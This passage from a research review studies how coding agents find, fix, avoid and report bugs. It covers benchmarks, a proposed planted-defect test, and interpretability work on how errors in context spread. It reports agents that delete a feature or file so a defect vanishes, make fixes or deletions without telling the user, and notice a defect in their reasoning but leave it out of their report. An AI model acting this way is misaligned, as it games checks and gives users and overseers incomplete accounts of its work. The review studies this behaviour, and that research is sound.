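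The best model, GPT-5.6 Sol, fixed 4.7% of the bugs, and Claude Opus 5 fixed 1.3%. To find out what made the task so hard, Lieret and colleagues gave two models more information about the 684 bugs in 20 of the projects.

| What the agent received | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-5.6 Luna |
|---|---|---|
| Only the project | 4.8% | 2.0% |
| Names of the files to change | 11.0% | 4.8% |
| Line numbers to change | 19.2% | 10.7% |
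| Line numbers, with a separate run for each bug | 39.2% | 31.3% |
| Issue reports | 75.3% | 36.8% |
| Issue reports and line numbers, with a separate run for each bug | 87.3% | 82.9% |

With issue reports, Sol repaired three-quarters of the bugs. Luna repaired only 36.8%, but it reached 82.9% when it also had line numbers and a separate run for each bug. With line numbers but no issue reports, Sol fixed only 39.2%, even working on one bug at a time. After 140 actions in the main experiment, Sol had read 18.5% of the files that needed a repair, but it had fixed all the known bugs in only 1.7% of them.

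In *Benchmarking Coding Agents for Proactive Bug Fixing without Issue Reports*, Li, Deng and colleagues (2026) made the search easier. For each task in their benchmark, Active-SWE, they named the files that the developers later changed to fix the bug, and told the agent to find and fix high-impact bugs in them. Claude Opus 4.8 did best, resolving 20.0% of 400 tasks. On a smaller set of tasks, Opus 4.8 resolved 59.0% with an issue report and 26.0% without one, while the open model GLM-5.2 resolved 58.0% with a report and 17.0% without.

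In another test, GLM-5.2 resolved fewer tasks when it had more files to review. It resolved 15.0% with only the relevant files, 10.0% with 20 more files, and 2.5% with every source file in the project.

These scores leave out real bugs that the maintainers hadn't recorded. Li and colleagues also asked each agent to write tests for the bugs it had fixed, and had human experts compare the confirmed bugs with the recorded ones. The maintainers had recorded only 48.0% of the confirmed bugs that Opus 4.8 fixed and 9.6% of those that GPT-5.5 fixed.

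In *PROBE*, agents only had to report bugs, not fix them. *PROBE* took 20 projects as they stood on 1 January 2025 and compared the agents' reports with 2,457 bugs that maintainers fixed over the next 18 months. When one session covered a whole project, Claude Sonnet 5 found 0.6% of these bugs and GPT-5.6 Luna found 0.9%. Luna reported only 65 bugs across all 20 projects. *PROBE* then divided the projects into small groups of files and ran a separate session on each, 740 in total. With this setup, Luna found 7.6% of the bugs, and the best configuration, GPT-5.6 Sol with high reasoning effort, found 20.8%.

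Only 6.7% of the reports from that configuration matched a bug the maintainers had fixed, but most of the other reports were probably correct too. Across nine models, a panel of judge models judged 84% of sampled unmatched reports to be real bugs, and a human grader usually agreed with the panel.

The agents tended to find different kinds of bugs from those maintainers fixed. Wrong arithmetic or comparisons made up 18.5% of the agents' reports but 9.9% of the maintainers' fixes. Missing code for a supported kind of input made up 7.7% of reports and 18.0% of fixes. Many mutation operators produce wrong arithmetic or comparisons, so a test that used only mutants from those operators could overstate how often agents notice the bugs that maintainers fix.

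All three benchmarks tell the agent to look for bugs, so they are a poor guide to what it would report during another task. An agent writing `mean_first` isn't told to search, which should make it less likely to find a defect. On the other hand, it may read one short file closely instead of searching through hundreds.

### Avoiding a defect that the task doesn't mention

*Do Coding Agents Catch Their Own Bugs?* (Patel, Liao and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on ordinary programming tasks without telling them to look for bugs. Its benchmark, Foresight-SWE, is built from 212 pairs of changes to open-source projects. In each pair, the second change repairs a defect that the first introduced, typically about three months earlier. The agent sees the project as it was before the first change and has to carry out the same task as that change. Hidden tests then check whether the agent completed the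 task and whether its code has the defect that the second change repaired.

One pair comes from pytest, a tool for running Python tests. A contributor changed how pytest recognises a virtual environment, a folder with its own copy of Python and its libraries. The new code looked for a standard marker file that the popular environment manager conda doesn't create, so pytest started collecting tests from installed packages. Users reported the problem 23 days later.

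On average, the 11 models completed the original task in 60.7% of cases, but they completed it and avoided the later defect in only 14.8%. Claude Opus 5 had the highest rate of doing both, at 24.5%. All 11 models failed one task whose later repair took a single line. The task was to swap two steps, after which the program read a generator twice. A Python generator yields its values only once, so the second read returned nothing.

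Patel and colleagues also described the later defect to five of the models and asked them to repair it. The models succeeded in 91.2% of cases. Without the description, they completed the original task and avoided the defect in only 19.9% of cases. The comparison is slightly unfair because the lower figure also requires success at the original task, but even without that requirement, the models passed only 27.6% of the hidden tests for the later defect.

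Some of the failures occurred because the models weren't looking for problems. A prompt that asked the agent to consider edge cases and details missing from the task description raised the rate of full success from 18.4% to 31.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol and from 24.5% to 32.6% for Opus 5, but lowered it from 17.0% to 13.7% for Claude Sonnet 5. Having Opus 5 review its finished work raised its rate to 35.9%, but it then completed the original task in 68.4% of cases instead of 77.8%, because some of its extra edits broke working code.

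Foresight-SWE measures whether an agent avoids a defect in its own change, using only tests to score it. An agent that warned "this won't recognise conda environments" but left the code as it was would get no credit for the warning. Full credit would go to an agent that avoided the defect only because it happened to choose a different method.

### Repair by deletion

An agent can also get rid of a defect by deleting the code that contains it. Wynter (2026), in *Fixed or Deleted?*, planted 31 defects in 25 pull requests to open-source projects and left another five pull requests correct. Each pull request added a small feature. Three Claude models of different sizes had to review each pull request against the project's conventions and fix any problems it introduced. Each model worked on each pull request five times, giving 125 runs per model on the defective ones.

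| Model working alone | Repaired | Defect gone, but feature removed | Defect still present |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 35 | 13 | 77 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 59 | 31 | 35 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 56 | 44 | 25 |

The middle column mostly counts runs in which the agent deleted or emptied a file that the pull request had added. If a new file contains an import that the project's rules forbid, deleting the file removes the import but also the feature the developer wanted. A scorer that checked only whether the defect was gone would give Fable 80% and Sonnet 72%, although Sonnet made slightly more real repairs.

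A deletion can go unnoticed in the final code even if the file is still there. Wynter inspected the apparent repairs from all versions of the experiment and found that 21 in Python had kept the file but deleted the validation code the pull request was supposed to add.

Many of the planted defects broke project rules that an agent could hardly have known. In the 45 runs where the code itself revealed the defect, the three models working alone made 44 repairs. In the 135 runs with a broken architecture rule, such as a ban on imports between two parts of the project, they made only 37. Projects often describe such rules only in guides for contributors, or don't write them down at all. The low overall repair rates therefore mostly reflect how hard it is to work out the rules, and are weak evidence that agents overlook recognisable bugs.

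The agents also changed pull requests that were correct. Haiku edited the code in 16 of 25 runs, Sonnet in all 25, and Fable in 20. In its other five runs, Fable removed the new feature. The instruction to fix any problems may have led the agents to expect some, which is another reason not to treat these runs as a test of unprompted behaviour.

Wynter also gave the agents reports from CodeAssure, a commercial checker that her company develops. The reports located each violation and stated what the repair should achieve. They raised Haiku's repair rate from 26% to 69%, Sonnet's from 46% to 90%, and Fable's from 45% to 93%, excluding repairs that didn't compile or had lost the feature. These figures depend partly on a warning that the checker gives when an agent deletes a file. Without that warning, Sonnet removed the feature in 29 runs instead of 2, and Fable in 17 instead of none. Describing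 a defect to an agent therefore doesn't ensure that it will repair the code the way the developer wants.

One pull request is more relevant to unrequested defects. It added a required parameter to a function but left four existing calls without it, and the checker reported only one of them. In four of five runs, Haiku fixed the reported call and left the other three broken, although it fixed all four in every run without the checker. Sonnet and Fable avoided the problem by giving the parameter a default value. This is only one case, but it suggests that pointing a smaller model to one defect can make it less likely to fix similar ones nearby.

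Wynter's scoring covers only the code, so an agent that wrote "I deleted the new file because it broke a project rule" gets the same score as one that deleted it without telling anybody. The difference is large for the user, because the message gives them a chance to restore the file.

### What developers want their models to do

*Claude's Constitution* (Askell and Carlsmith, January 2026) describes how Anthropic wants its Claude models to behave. If a user asks for help with one bug, for example, Anthropic wants Claude to mention any others it notices, because the user presumably cares about the whole program, but "not necessarily fix" them.

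By this standard, an agent that notices the error in `sum_first` should mention it, not just fix it, even if the user asked only for `mean_first`. But the policy doesn't require Claude to search for bugs, so an agent that read `sum_first` without noticing the error would not have violated it. To test whether a model follows the policy, an experimenter therefore has to determine whether a model that didn't mention the error had noticed it.

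Askell and Carlsmith also advise against unnecessary warnings and caveats. A report that listed every questionable line in a project would bury the few defects the user needs to know about.

The overview of OpenAI's corresponding document, the *Model Spec* (2025), sets the goal of models that are useful, safe and aligned with the needs of users and developers. That goal could support different responses to a bug the user didn't ask about. The user asked only for `mean_first`, but presumably wants it to be part of a working program.

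OpenAI has published prompts that test whether its models follow the Model Spec, along with the results. These prompts cover text-only interactions, while the company tests agentic behaviour internally. The published results therefore don't show how often its agents report bugs they come across while working on something else.

### A planted-defect test of unprompted flagging

To measure whether an agent reports defects unprompted, an experimenter has to give it a task other than finding defects, put the defect in code that the agent will read, and score what the agent tells the user. None of the five experiments does all three.

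| Experiment | What it tests | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Lieret and colleagues | Finding and fixing | The agent has no other task, and its report doesn't count |
| Li and colleagues | Finding and fixing | The same, with the search limited to named files |
| *PROBE* | Finding and reporting | The agent has no other task |
| Patel and colleagues | Avoiding | The defect isn't in the original code, and a warning doesn't count |
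| Wynter | Finding and fixing | The task is to fix problems, and the agent's report doesn't count |

The missing test could use `sum_first`. The experimenter would plant `range(n - 1)` in a real project, make sure the project's tests still pass, and ask an agent for a new function in the same file. The request would not mention bugs or a review. The agent would write its final report in its usual way, not on a form with a heading such as "Other problems found", because that heading would prompt it to look for them.

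If the new function is `mean_first`, the agent may call `sum_first`, get a wrong answer and have to deal with the defect to finish its task. If the new function is `max_first`, which returns the largest of the first n values, the agent doesn't need `sum_first` and nothing fails. Its only reason to mention the defect is that the user would want to know. Comparing the two tasks would show whether agents report defects in general or only those that interfere with their task.

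The experimenter could also vary the instructions:

- **A plain request for the function.** This measures what the agent does by default.
- **The same request, with an instruction to change nothing else.** The agent can no longer correct `sum_first`, so the only way it can help the user with the defect is to flag it.
- **The same request, with an invitation to mention other bugs.** If the agent flags many more defects than it does by default, then it could have found more of them but either didn't look or didn't report what it saw.

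Every version needs a matched control with the correct `sum_first`, because inviting agents to mention bugs may also lead to more false alarms. The planted defects should include not only off-by-one errors and changed operators but also some that agents rarely report, such as missing code for a supported kind of input.

The experimenter would score the code and the final report separately. The code would have to pass the tests for `sum_first` and for any function that uses it, so deleting or emptying `sum_first` wouldn't count as a repair.

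| What happened to `sum_first` | The report identifies the defect | The report does not identify the defect |
|---|---|---|
| Corrected | Flag and fix | Silent fix |
| Left as it was | Flag without fixing | Silence or inability |
| Deleted or emptied | Deletion with an explanation | Unexplained deletion |

Under this scoring, a fix reported only as "I also tidied up `sum_first`" would count as silent, because that doesn't identify the defect. The experimenter should record flags in code comments separately from those in the report, because the user may never open the file.

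If an agent left the function unchanged and didn't mention the defect, the record of its actions shows whether it opened the defective lines. Unless it opened them, the run can't show whether it would report a defect it had read. For an agent that did open them, asking the model directly about the code in a new session can help to show whether it was unable to recognize the defect or just didn't report it. The agent's written reasoning may provide more direct evidence. If it wrote "this loop looks one short, but that's outside the task" and left this out of its report, it noticed the defect and kept silent. Reasoning that doesn't mention the loop is weaker evidence that the agent missed the defect, because a model may not write down everything that affects its answer.

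The test also needs repeated runs. In *PROBE*, only 57% of the bugs that GPT-5.6 Luna reported in one run were also reported in another, so a single run per task would not reliably show what an agent usually flags.

If flags are rare, the experiment needs many tasks. Suppose an agent flags the defect in 12% of defective contexts and wrongly criticises the same loop in 2% of the controls. With one run of each version, and assuming the two results for each task are independent, McNemar's test would need about 100 tasks for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If the agent flagged only 5% of the defects, the test would need almost 600 tasks.

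## What makes an error in the context pull later output towards it?

Pretraining rewards a model for predicting more bugs after a bug. Researchers have traced parts of how models do this, in smaller models and mostly on tasks much simpler than programming.

### Copying what came next

Nearly all current language models are transformers, which process text in a stack of layers. For each token, a transformer keeps a list of numbers that every layer updates. Each layer has several attention heads, which bring information from earlier tokens into that list.

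*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) describes two kinds of attention head that together continue a repeated pattern. Suppose a model has the defective `sum_first` in its context and has so far written `for i in range(n` in `mean_first`.

1. As the model reads `sum_first`, a previous-token head adds to each token some information about the token before it. The minus sign in `range(n - 1)` now carries the information that it came after an `n`.
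2. When the model reaches the new `n`, an induction head in a later layer picks out earlier tokens that came after an `n`, including that minus sign.
3. The induction head raises the probability that the next token is a minus sign.

The same steps then make `1` more likely after the minus sign. The process needs two layers because the token to be copied has no information about the token before it until an attention head adds it, as *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) explains.

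These steps work the same way whether or not the code is correct. With the matched control, the same heads favour a closing bracket and therefore the correct loop. Even in the defective file, one matching token doesn't determine the output, because the `n` in `def sum_first(values, n):` comes just before a closing bracket and so favours `range(n)`. Larger models seem to match more than single tokens. *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning* (2024) studied Llama-3-8B and InternLM2-20B on sequences of words from different categories. Blocking the heads' attention to tokens that had followed earlier words of the same category made the models worse at the task.

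Models can also copy a failed attempt despite an explicit error message. Gumaan (2026), in *Feedback That Backfires*, tested six small models on two tasks, one of which was to repair short Python programs using real error messages. Every model became more likely to repeat a failed attempt once the attempt and its error message were in the context. Across a fixed set of possible actions, the probability of repeating the failed one rose from 0.06 to 0.54. To find out why, Gumaan kept the failed action in the context but replaced the error message with a success message or a neutral acknowledgement. The text of the action itself accounted for 83% of the effect, and marking it as a failure made little difference. The largest model had only 1.7 billion parameters, so the results are weak evidence about current coding agents.

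### Correct answers that later layers override

A model that copies a mistake might still have computed the right answer before producing its output. Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt (2023), in *Overthinking the Truth*, looked for such answers in 11 models as they classified short texts. Each prompt contained up to 40 labelled examples. In some prompts all the labels were right, and in others each category always had the same wrong label, such as "sport" for every vegetable.

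False examples lowered accuracy, and more of them tended to lower it further. On tasks with more than two labels, GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, increasingly chose the specific wrong label the examples had taught.

Halawi and colleagues then applied the model's final output step to the activations in earlier layers, which shows what the model would have answered if it had stopped there. In the early layers, accuracy was about the same after true and false examples. The two accuracies diverged at a certain depth, which in GPT-J was between layers 13 and 14 on nearly every dataset. Beyond that depth, accuracy after false examples fell from layer to layer.

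The table shows how switching off parts of GPT-J after layer 16 affected its average accuracy, in percent, over 14 datasets.

| What the researchers switched off | After false examples | After true examples |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 37.4 | 65.5 |
| All later layers | 47.7 | 64.0 |
| Only the later attention heads | 47.6 | 64.5 |
| Only the other parts of the later layers | 38.0 | 65.8 |

Nearly all the harm in the later layers therefore came from attention heads, the parts that can bring in information from the false examples. But removing the later layers recovered only about a third of the loss in GPT-J, and the gains were much smaller in GPT2-XL (2.7 points) and GPT-NeoX (0.9 points).

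The researchers next searched for "false induction heads", individual attention heads that attended to the labels of earlier examples from the same category. Switching off five of them, about 1% of GPT-J's heads, closed the accuracy gap between prompts with true and false examples by an average of 38.9%. Switching off five random heads hardly helped. They had picked the five false induction heads using a toy dataset of vegetables, sports and animals, but switching them off also helped on real datasets such as financial news.

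More than 60% of the gap remained. The search may have missed some of the responsible heads, and setting a head's output to zero can disturb the rest of the model.

Consistently wrong labels could also be a private code that the user wants the model to follow. To check this, Halawi and colleagues replaced "Positive" and "Negative" with "A" and "B" in one dataset. After false examples, the early layers still did better than chance with the real words, but not with the letters. The early layers were therefore using the ordinary meaning of the labels, while the later layers were following the pattern in the prompt.

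By analogy, a code model might favour `range(n)` in its middle layers and `range(n - 1)` by the end. Halawi and colleagues suggest the similar case of a beginner who always uses the wrong method name, but they didn't test any code. Whether code models carry an internal signal of correctness is a separate question.

### Learning "one off" as a rule

An induction head can only repeat what is already in the context. In *Function Induction and Task Generalization*, Ye, Jia and Ren (2025) showed that models can also learn a mistake as a rule and apply it to new cases. They gave six models sums such as 1+1=3 and 2+2=5, followed by 3+3=. A model that has learned to add one answers 7. In the main test, the off-by-one answer never appeared among the examples, so the model couldn't copy it.

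All six models learned the rule to some extent, and they did better with more examples. With eight examples, Llama-3 (8B) and Phi-4 were almost perfect.

Ye and colleagues then traced the computation in Gemma-2, a 9-billion-parameter model from Google. They propose that it works like this:

1. At the equals sign in "1+1=", the model computes 2. The next token is 3, and previous-token heads record the mismatch there.
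2. At the last equals sign, "function induction" heads retrieve the recorded mismatches from the examples and add the instruction "one more" to the model's own answer of 6.
3. Heads in the last two layers combine the results into 7.

Six function induction heads were essential to the shift. With 16 examples, Gemma-2 gave the shifted answer 86% of the time. When the researchers replaced the output of those six heads with their output on ordinary sums, that rate fell to 0% and the model gave the true sum 100% of the time. The model could still add, but the heads had been changing its correct result, much as the later layers did in GPT-J.

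The same six heads also helped the model shift letters in a simple cipher and choose the answer one letter after the correct one in multiple-choice questions. A conditional rule was harder to learn. In base-8 addition, where the digits need adjusting only for some sums, Gemma-2 missed the required adjustment more than 80% of the time.

In code, a model could reproduce a defect by inferring a rule from it, even without matching text to copy. Suppose the new function has parameters `items` and `count`, and the model writes `sum(items[:count - 1]) / count`. The name `count` never appears in `sum_first`, and the new code has no loop, so a head that matches exact tokens would find little to copy. A model that has learned "stop one short" could still make the mistake, treating the bug as if it were a convention of the project.

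The sums differ from `sum_first` in two important ways. In the addition task, the examples are the only sign of what the user wants, so 7 is a sensible answer, whereas `sum_first` has a docstring that contradicts its loop. The models also needed several examples (Gemma-2 reached only 33% with four), whereas a planted defect may appear just once.

### The effect of a model's own mistakes

Over a long session, the model's own work makes up more and more of the context. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) tested how past mistakes affect later ones. They gave models a list of words with a number for each, and in every turn the model had to look up a word and add its number to a running total. The researchers rewrote the model's earlier answers to make a chosen share of them wrong, then measured accuracy at turn 100.

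Sinha and colleagues found that the more errors the history contained, the more often the model got turn 100 wrong. They counted a turn as correct if the model added the right number to its previous total, even if that total was wrong, so the extra errors at turn 100 were new mistakes rather than old ones carried forward.

Size didn't protect the models. With an error-free history, models of more than 200 billion parameters were still almost perfect after 100 turns, but errors in the history lowered their accuracy too. (This is stronger evidence on size than the widening gap in Codex's scores.)

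Qwen3 models trained to reason before each answer were as accurate at turn 100 when all their earlier answers were wrong as when none were. Asking ordinary models to reason step by step was not enough to protect them from their earlier errors. Sinha and colleagues offer two explanations for the reasoning models' results. Reinforcement learning may have made these models less likely to continue whatever is in the context, or the models may not have used their old answers, which never appeared in their reasoning. Deleting the earlier turns also helped models that didn't reason.

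Carrying an old error forward is a different problem, equivalent to building on a defect. Serval (2026), in *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, had Qwen3-8B number a long series of records without reasoning, and added 10 to one of the numbers in its history. In all 20 runs, the model kept counting from the wrong number. When a reminder of the true count came before each later message, the model returned to the true count within two steps in all 20 runs.

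Building on past errors is common in real programming. In *FeatureArc*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) had ten current coding agents extend a software feature over 2 to 10 stages without telling them whether earlier stages had passed the hidden tests. The agents' code passed the tests for a stage's new behaviour 70.2% of the time when the previous stage had succeeded, but 22.6% of the time when it had failed. Every agent showed this gap, so weak agents can't explain all of it. Task difficulty can't either, because the rates were still 72.6% and 29.0% when the researchers compared agents on the same stage of the same task. They traced 72.9% of the failures in later stages at least partly to earlier defects. In 94.9% of the stages after a failure, the agent never noticed the earlier error.

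Neither Sinha and colleagues nor Wang and colleagues tested the same errors attributed to someone else. Their results show that errors in a model's own history harm its later output, but not whether they do more harm than errors attributed to another author.

### The same error under another name

Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, made that comparison using mathematical problems. The same wrong statement, such as "The answer is 3" for 1 + 1, appeared either at the end of the user's message or at the start of the model's own reply. Tsui then measured how often the model still reached the right answer, and defined the self-correction blind spot as

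$$1 - \frac{P(\text{right answer} \mid \text{error in the model's reply})}{P(\text{right answer} \mid \text{error in the user's message})}.$$

Across 14 open models without reasoning training, the blind spot averaged 64.5%. At that level, a model that recovers from 80% of the errors in a user's text recovers from only about 28% of the same errors in its own. The figure is not the share of all their own mistakes that models miss. When Tsui presented errors that models had really made and left uncorrected as the user's, the models caught only 4.3% to 10.8%. They may not have known how to correct the rest.

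Tsui attributes the blind spot mainly to training data. The typical answer in several common fine-tuning datasets contains no words that might introduce a correction, such as "wait" or "however", while answers written by reasoning models contain dozens. Adding "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89.3%, and reasoning models had little or no blind spot.

The test changes more than the apparent author, because the model begins a new reply after reading an error in the user's message but has to interrupt itself to correct one in its own reply. Chen, Su and colleagues (2026), in *The Self-Correction Illusion*, kept the wrong statement identical and changed only its label. Relabeling a model's "thought" as coming from an outside source, such as a user or a memory, raised the rate of explicit corrections by 23 to 93 percentage points. The increase was significant in 10 of 12 combinations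 of model and subject.

The evidence on code is less clear. *Self-Attribution Bias* (2026) reports that models often rated the same code more favourably when the conversation implied that they had written it, especially if they really had. But *Cross-Context Review* (Song, 2026) found little benefit from hiding the code's origin. Song planted five errors in each of 30 pieces of work by Claude Opus 4.6, ten of them Python programs, and had the model review them. On the programs, reviews in a new session had an F1 score of 40.7%, compared with 37.0% in the session that had produced the code. Across all 30 pieces, the difference was not significant.

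Models may also fail to recognise their own code when it is unlabelled. When *Style, Not Self* (2026) asked models which of two programs they had written, most tended to pick the longer one. Any effect of authorship is therefore more likely in a conversation, where labels separate the model's text from the user's, than in a project file with no named author.

### What copying can't explain

Showing an agent the right value doesn't always help it, which suggests that models do more than copy what they see. Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error*, studied agents that had entered a wrong value in a grid, such as a weekly meal plan. When the researchers edited the agent's history to show that it had entered the right value, but left the wrong one in the grid, the share of the remaining entries that the agent got right fell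 from 50% to 44%. When they instead left the history alone and added a note that pointed out the error and gave the right value, the share rose to 66%.

The agent may have used its history as a list of finished work and therefore not returned to an entry that looked correct. The experiment can't confirm this, because the note also differed from the edited history in position and apparent author. In a coding session, the equivalent mistake would be to correct `sum_first` in the conversation but leave the defect in the file.

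An error that an agent has already corrected may even help it recover from later errors of the same type. In *When to Intervene?* (2026), agents that had recovered from one error went on to recover from 76.0% of later errors of the same type, compared with 47.5% of errors of a different type. But the agents may just have been better at handling those types of error from the start.

### Predictions for planted-defect tests

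Most of these findings come from studies of text labels, arithmetic and logic puzzles, so they only suggest how models might respond to defective code. Tests with `sum_first` could check four predictions.

If models learn from examples, repeating the defect should make them more likely to reproduce it. An experimenter could write eight sibling functions with clear docstrings and put the off-by-one error in one, two, four or all eight of them. The correct siblings should weaken the effect. False examples lowered GPT-J's accuracy by 28 points when every label was wrong, but by 12 when half were right. To distinguish copying from learning a rule, the experimenter could write the error differently in each sibling. If the model then writes a new version, such as `while i + 1 < count`, it has made the same mistake without copying the faulty text. The base-8 result also suggests that an error that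 always stops a loop one short should spread more easily than one that does so only when n is even.

Similarity should matter most if the model is copying. An experimenter could test this by keeping the defect the same while gradually changing the names and opening lines of the requested function until it shares almost nothing with `sum_first`. Exact copying should then become rare, but a learned rule could still produce the defect. Some results on code already suggest that similarity matters, since Codex was misled by a wrong function only when the two functions began with the same lines.

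To test whether authorship matters, the experimenter could put the same `sum_first` in either an earlier user message or an earlier model reply, then ask for `mean_first` in a new message. The model starts a new reply in both cases, which avoids the main problem with Tsui's comparison. The blind spot suggests that the model will flag the defect less often when the code appears to be its own. But it may reproduce the defect equally often in both cases, because an induction head matches tokens regardless of who wrote them. Some of the defects should be ones the model actually made, since the bias in rating code was strongest for those.

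Reasoning before answering should make the model less likely to reproduce the defect, but it may do less to stop the model from building on it. A model can reason carefully about how to compute a mean and still call `sum_first` without reading its loop. Reasoning could also make matters worse if the model starts from the faulty code, as may have happened when Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote tests for buggy Java methods. The experimenter should therefore compare the same model with and without reasoning, and record whether its reasoning starts from the docstring or the loop.

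## Does a model register a defect internally when it does not mention it?

Suppose a model reads the defective `sum_first`, copies `range(n - 1)` into `mean_first` and never mentions the loop. It may have processed the loop like any other code, or its internal state may have differed in response to the error without affecting what it wrote. The output is the same in both cases, so scoring it can't distinguish them. Asking the model whether it noticed the error can't either, because the question may prompt it to check the code again.

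Researchers who have a model's weights can examine its activations, the numbers it computes for each token. They can train a probe, a simple classifier that takes activations as input, on labelled examples such as correct and mutated programs. Training finds a set of probe weights, which define a direction, that makes the weighted sum of the activations high for one group and low for the other. If the sum also separates programs not used in training, the activations contain some information about the difference.

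A sparse autoencoder needs no labels. It is a second, much simpler network that learns to rebuild the activations x from a large dictionary of directions $d_i$:

$$\hat{x} = b + \sum_i f_i(x)\, d_i,$$

where b is a constant and training keeps most of the strengths $f_i(x)$ at zero. Each entry in the dictionary is called a feature, and researchers work out what it represents by looking at the text that activates it.

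Both tools show what someone can read from the activations. Researchers use steering to test whether a direction affects the output. They add the direction to the activations while the model runs, or hold a feature at a chosen strength, and see what the model writes.

### The code error feature in Claude 3 Sonnet

Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, trained sparse autoencoders on Claude 3 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in March 2024. One of the roughly one million features in their smallest dictionary became active when the model read this Python session, in which the function misspells `right`:

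```python
>>> def add(left, right):
...     return left + rihgt
...
>>> add(1, 2)
```

The feature also responded to the same misspelt name in C and Scheme, but not to "turn rihgt" in English walking directions. It responded to other errors too: division by zero, a request to repeat a message −1 times, writing past the end of an array and the false assertion `1==2`.

The researchers then held the feature at multiples of its highest natural strength.

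| Code in the prompt | Strength of the feature | What the model wrote |
|---|---|---|
| Correct `add` | 3 times its maximum | An error message, although nothing was wrong |
| Misspelt `add` | Unchanged | The real error message, that `rihgt` is not defined |
| Misspelt `add` | −5 times its maximum | 3, the answer a correct function would give |
| Misspelt `add`, then the marker for a new line of input | −5 times its maximum | The function again, spelt correctly |

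The feature therefore influences what the model writes, at least when its activation is changed this much. The rewriting in the last row depended on details of the prompt, and the table shows single examples, not success rates.

Most of the reported triggers are errors that make a program crash, and the prompts were transcripts of a Python session, in which an error message usually follows a crash. The feature may therefore partly represent the expectation that an error message comes next. If so, it would be little help in detecting the defect in `sum_first`, which runs without an error and returns the wrong number. Templeton and colleagues suspect that the model has many features for different kinds of error, so another one might respond to a loop that stops early.

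A feature's name can also mislead. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* points out that researchers name features after the text that activates them most strongly. Weaker activations are much more common and often have nothing to do with the name, as the published data on a "Golden Gate Bridge" feature show. The post argues that the code error feature would be a poor way to detect errors for the same reason, since a low threshold would give many false positives and a high one would miss real errors.

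### Predicting failure before any code exists

In *Mechanistic Interpretability of Code Correctness in LLMs via Sparse Autoencoders*, Tahimic and Cheng (2025) searched for features that predict whether a model's code will pass its tests. They used Gemma-2-2b, a 2-billion-parameter Google model, on basic Python problems. One feature predicted incorrect code with an F1 score of 0.821, while the best feature for correct code reached only 0.504. They conclude that the model represents errors as anomalies but has no comparable representation of correctness.

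A simpler explanation for the difference is that the test set had more failing programs than passing ones. The reported percentages fit a set of 272 failing programs and 116 passing ones. On that set, predicting failure every time would give an F1 score of 0.824, and predicting success every time would give 0.460. The two features were equally weak by a measure that doesn't depend on how many programs fail. Given one failing and one passing program, each would pick the right one only about 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

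Tahimic and Cheng chose separate features for steering. Strengthening the "correct" one repaired 4.04% of the failing programs in the same test set (11 programs) and broke 14.66% of the passing ones (17 programs). Removing this feature's direction from the model's weights broke 83.6% of the passing programs, compared with 19.0% for an unrelated direction. But after the removal the model often wrote only comments or nothing, so the direction seems to be needed for writing code in general, and the result isn't evidence that the model uses it to judge whether code is right.

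For planted defects, it matters when the activations are read. Tahimic and Cheng read them at the last token of the prompt, before the model had written anything. *Minimal Prompt Perturbations Lead to Code Vulnerabilities* (2026) trained probes at the same point to predict whether the code would be functional and secure. A signal at that point can't be a reaction to a mistake in the model's own code, which doesn't exist yet, and may just reflect how hard the task is.

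### Telling correct programs from incorrect ones

Ribeiro, Spiess and colleagues (2025), in *On LLMs' Internal Representation of Code Correctness*, had models read finished programs. For each of a small set of tasks, they recorded a model's activations for a correct and an incorrect solution and took the difference. They then found the main direction along which these differences varied. To test this direction, they gave the model four programs for a new task, one of them correct, and chose the program that scored highest along it.

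Across four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, this method chose the correct program in 50% to 56% of tasks from BigCodeBench, a set of problems that use many software libraries, and in 41% to 61% of HumanEval tasks. Choosing the program to which the model gave the highest probability worked in only 5% to 6% of BigCodeBench tasks and 21% to 37% of HumanEval tasks. On BigCodeBench, asking the model how correct each program was worked better than choosing by probability, but worse than using the internal direction.

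The 5% to 6% is far below the 25% expected from guessing, evidently because the models found code by other models more predictable. The correct program was always the benchmark's own reference solution, and language models always wrote the three incorrect ones. This is a problem with the test, because a direction fitted to such pairs could succeed partly by recognising the style of a reference solution. The direction also transferred poorly. When the researchers fitted it to 20 artificial problems, one model's score on BigCodeBench fell to 12%.

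Style can't be the whole explanation, because the method also helped to choose among several programs from the same model. On BigCodeBench, the best of several versions of the method did modestly better than random choice. It raised the share of tasks solved by an average of 51.1% relative to a single attempt, compared with 32.5% for random choice.

Comparing correct code with mutated copies of it can remove differences in style. In *On the Robustness of LLMs' Internal Representation of Code Correctness*, Ribeiro, Abdulsattar and colleagues (2026) applied 20 mutation operators to the reference solutions and kept the mutants that failed a test. They then fitted a direction in the activations of the same four models to the originals and their mutants. The table compares this direction with one fitted to reference solutions and language models' failed attempts. The figures are averages over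 the four models and several ways of reading the activations.

| Test | Fitted to failed attempts | Fitted to mutants | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose the correct one of four programs, BigCodeBench | 56.7% | 19.6% | 25% |
| Choose the correct one of four programs, HumanEval | 52.8% | 47.6% | 25% |
| Tell a new original from its mutant, BigCodeBench | – | 83.3% | 50% |
| Tell a new original from its mutant, HumanEval | – | 71.6% | 50% |

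The direction fitted to mutants was good at recognising new mutants, but it was useless for judging independently written programs on BigCodeBench. Reading from a better layer raised the 19.6% to 32.9%, still far below 56.7%. Ribeiro, Abdulsattar and colleagues conclude that telling a program from its own mutant and judging an independent attempt are different abilities. These models may have no general "correctness" direction.

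The last two rows are the relevant ones for an experiment with planted defects, and they are encouraging because the activations usually differ in a consistent way between a program and a copy with one small error. However, the direction that separates them may respond to odd code rather than wrong code. The most common mutation in BigCodeBench deleted a statement, and others replaced a condition with `True` or a returned value with `None`. These changes would look strange in many programs. Dinh and colleagues had already found that a model's token probabilities often reveal an altered operator.

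### Signals that don't reach the answer

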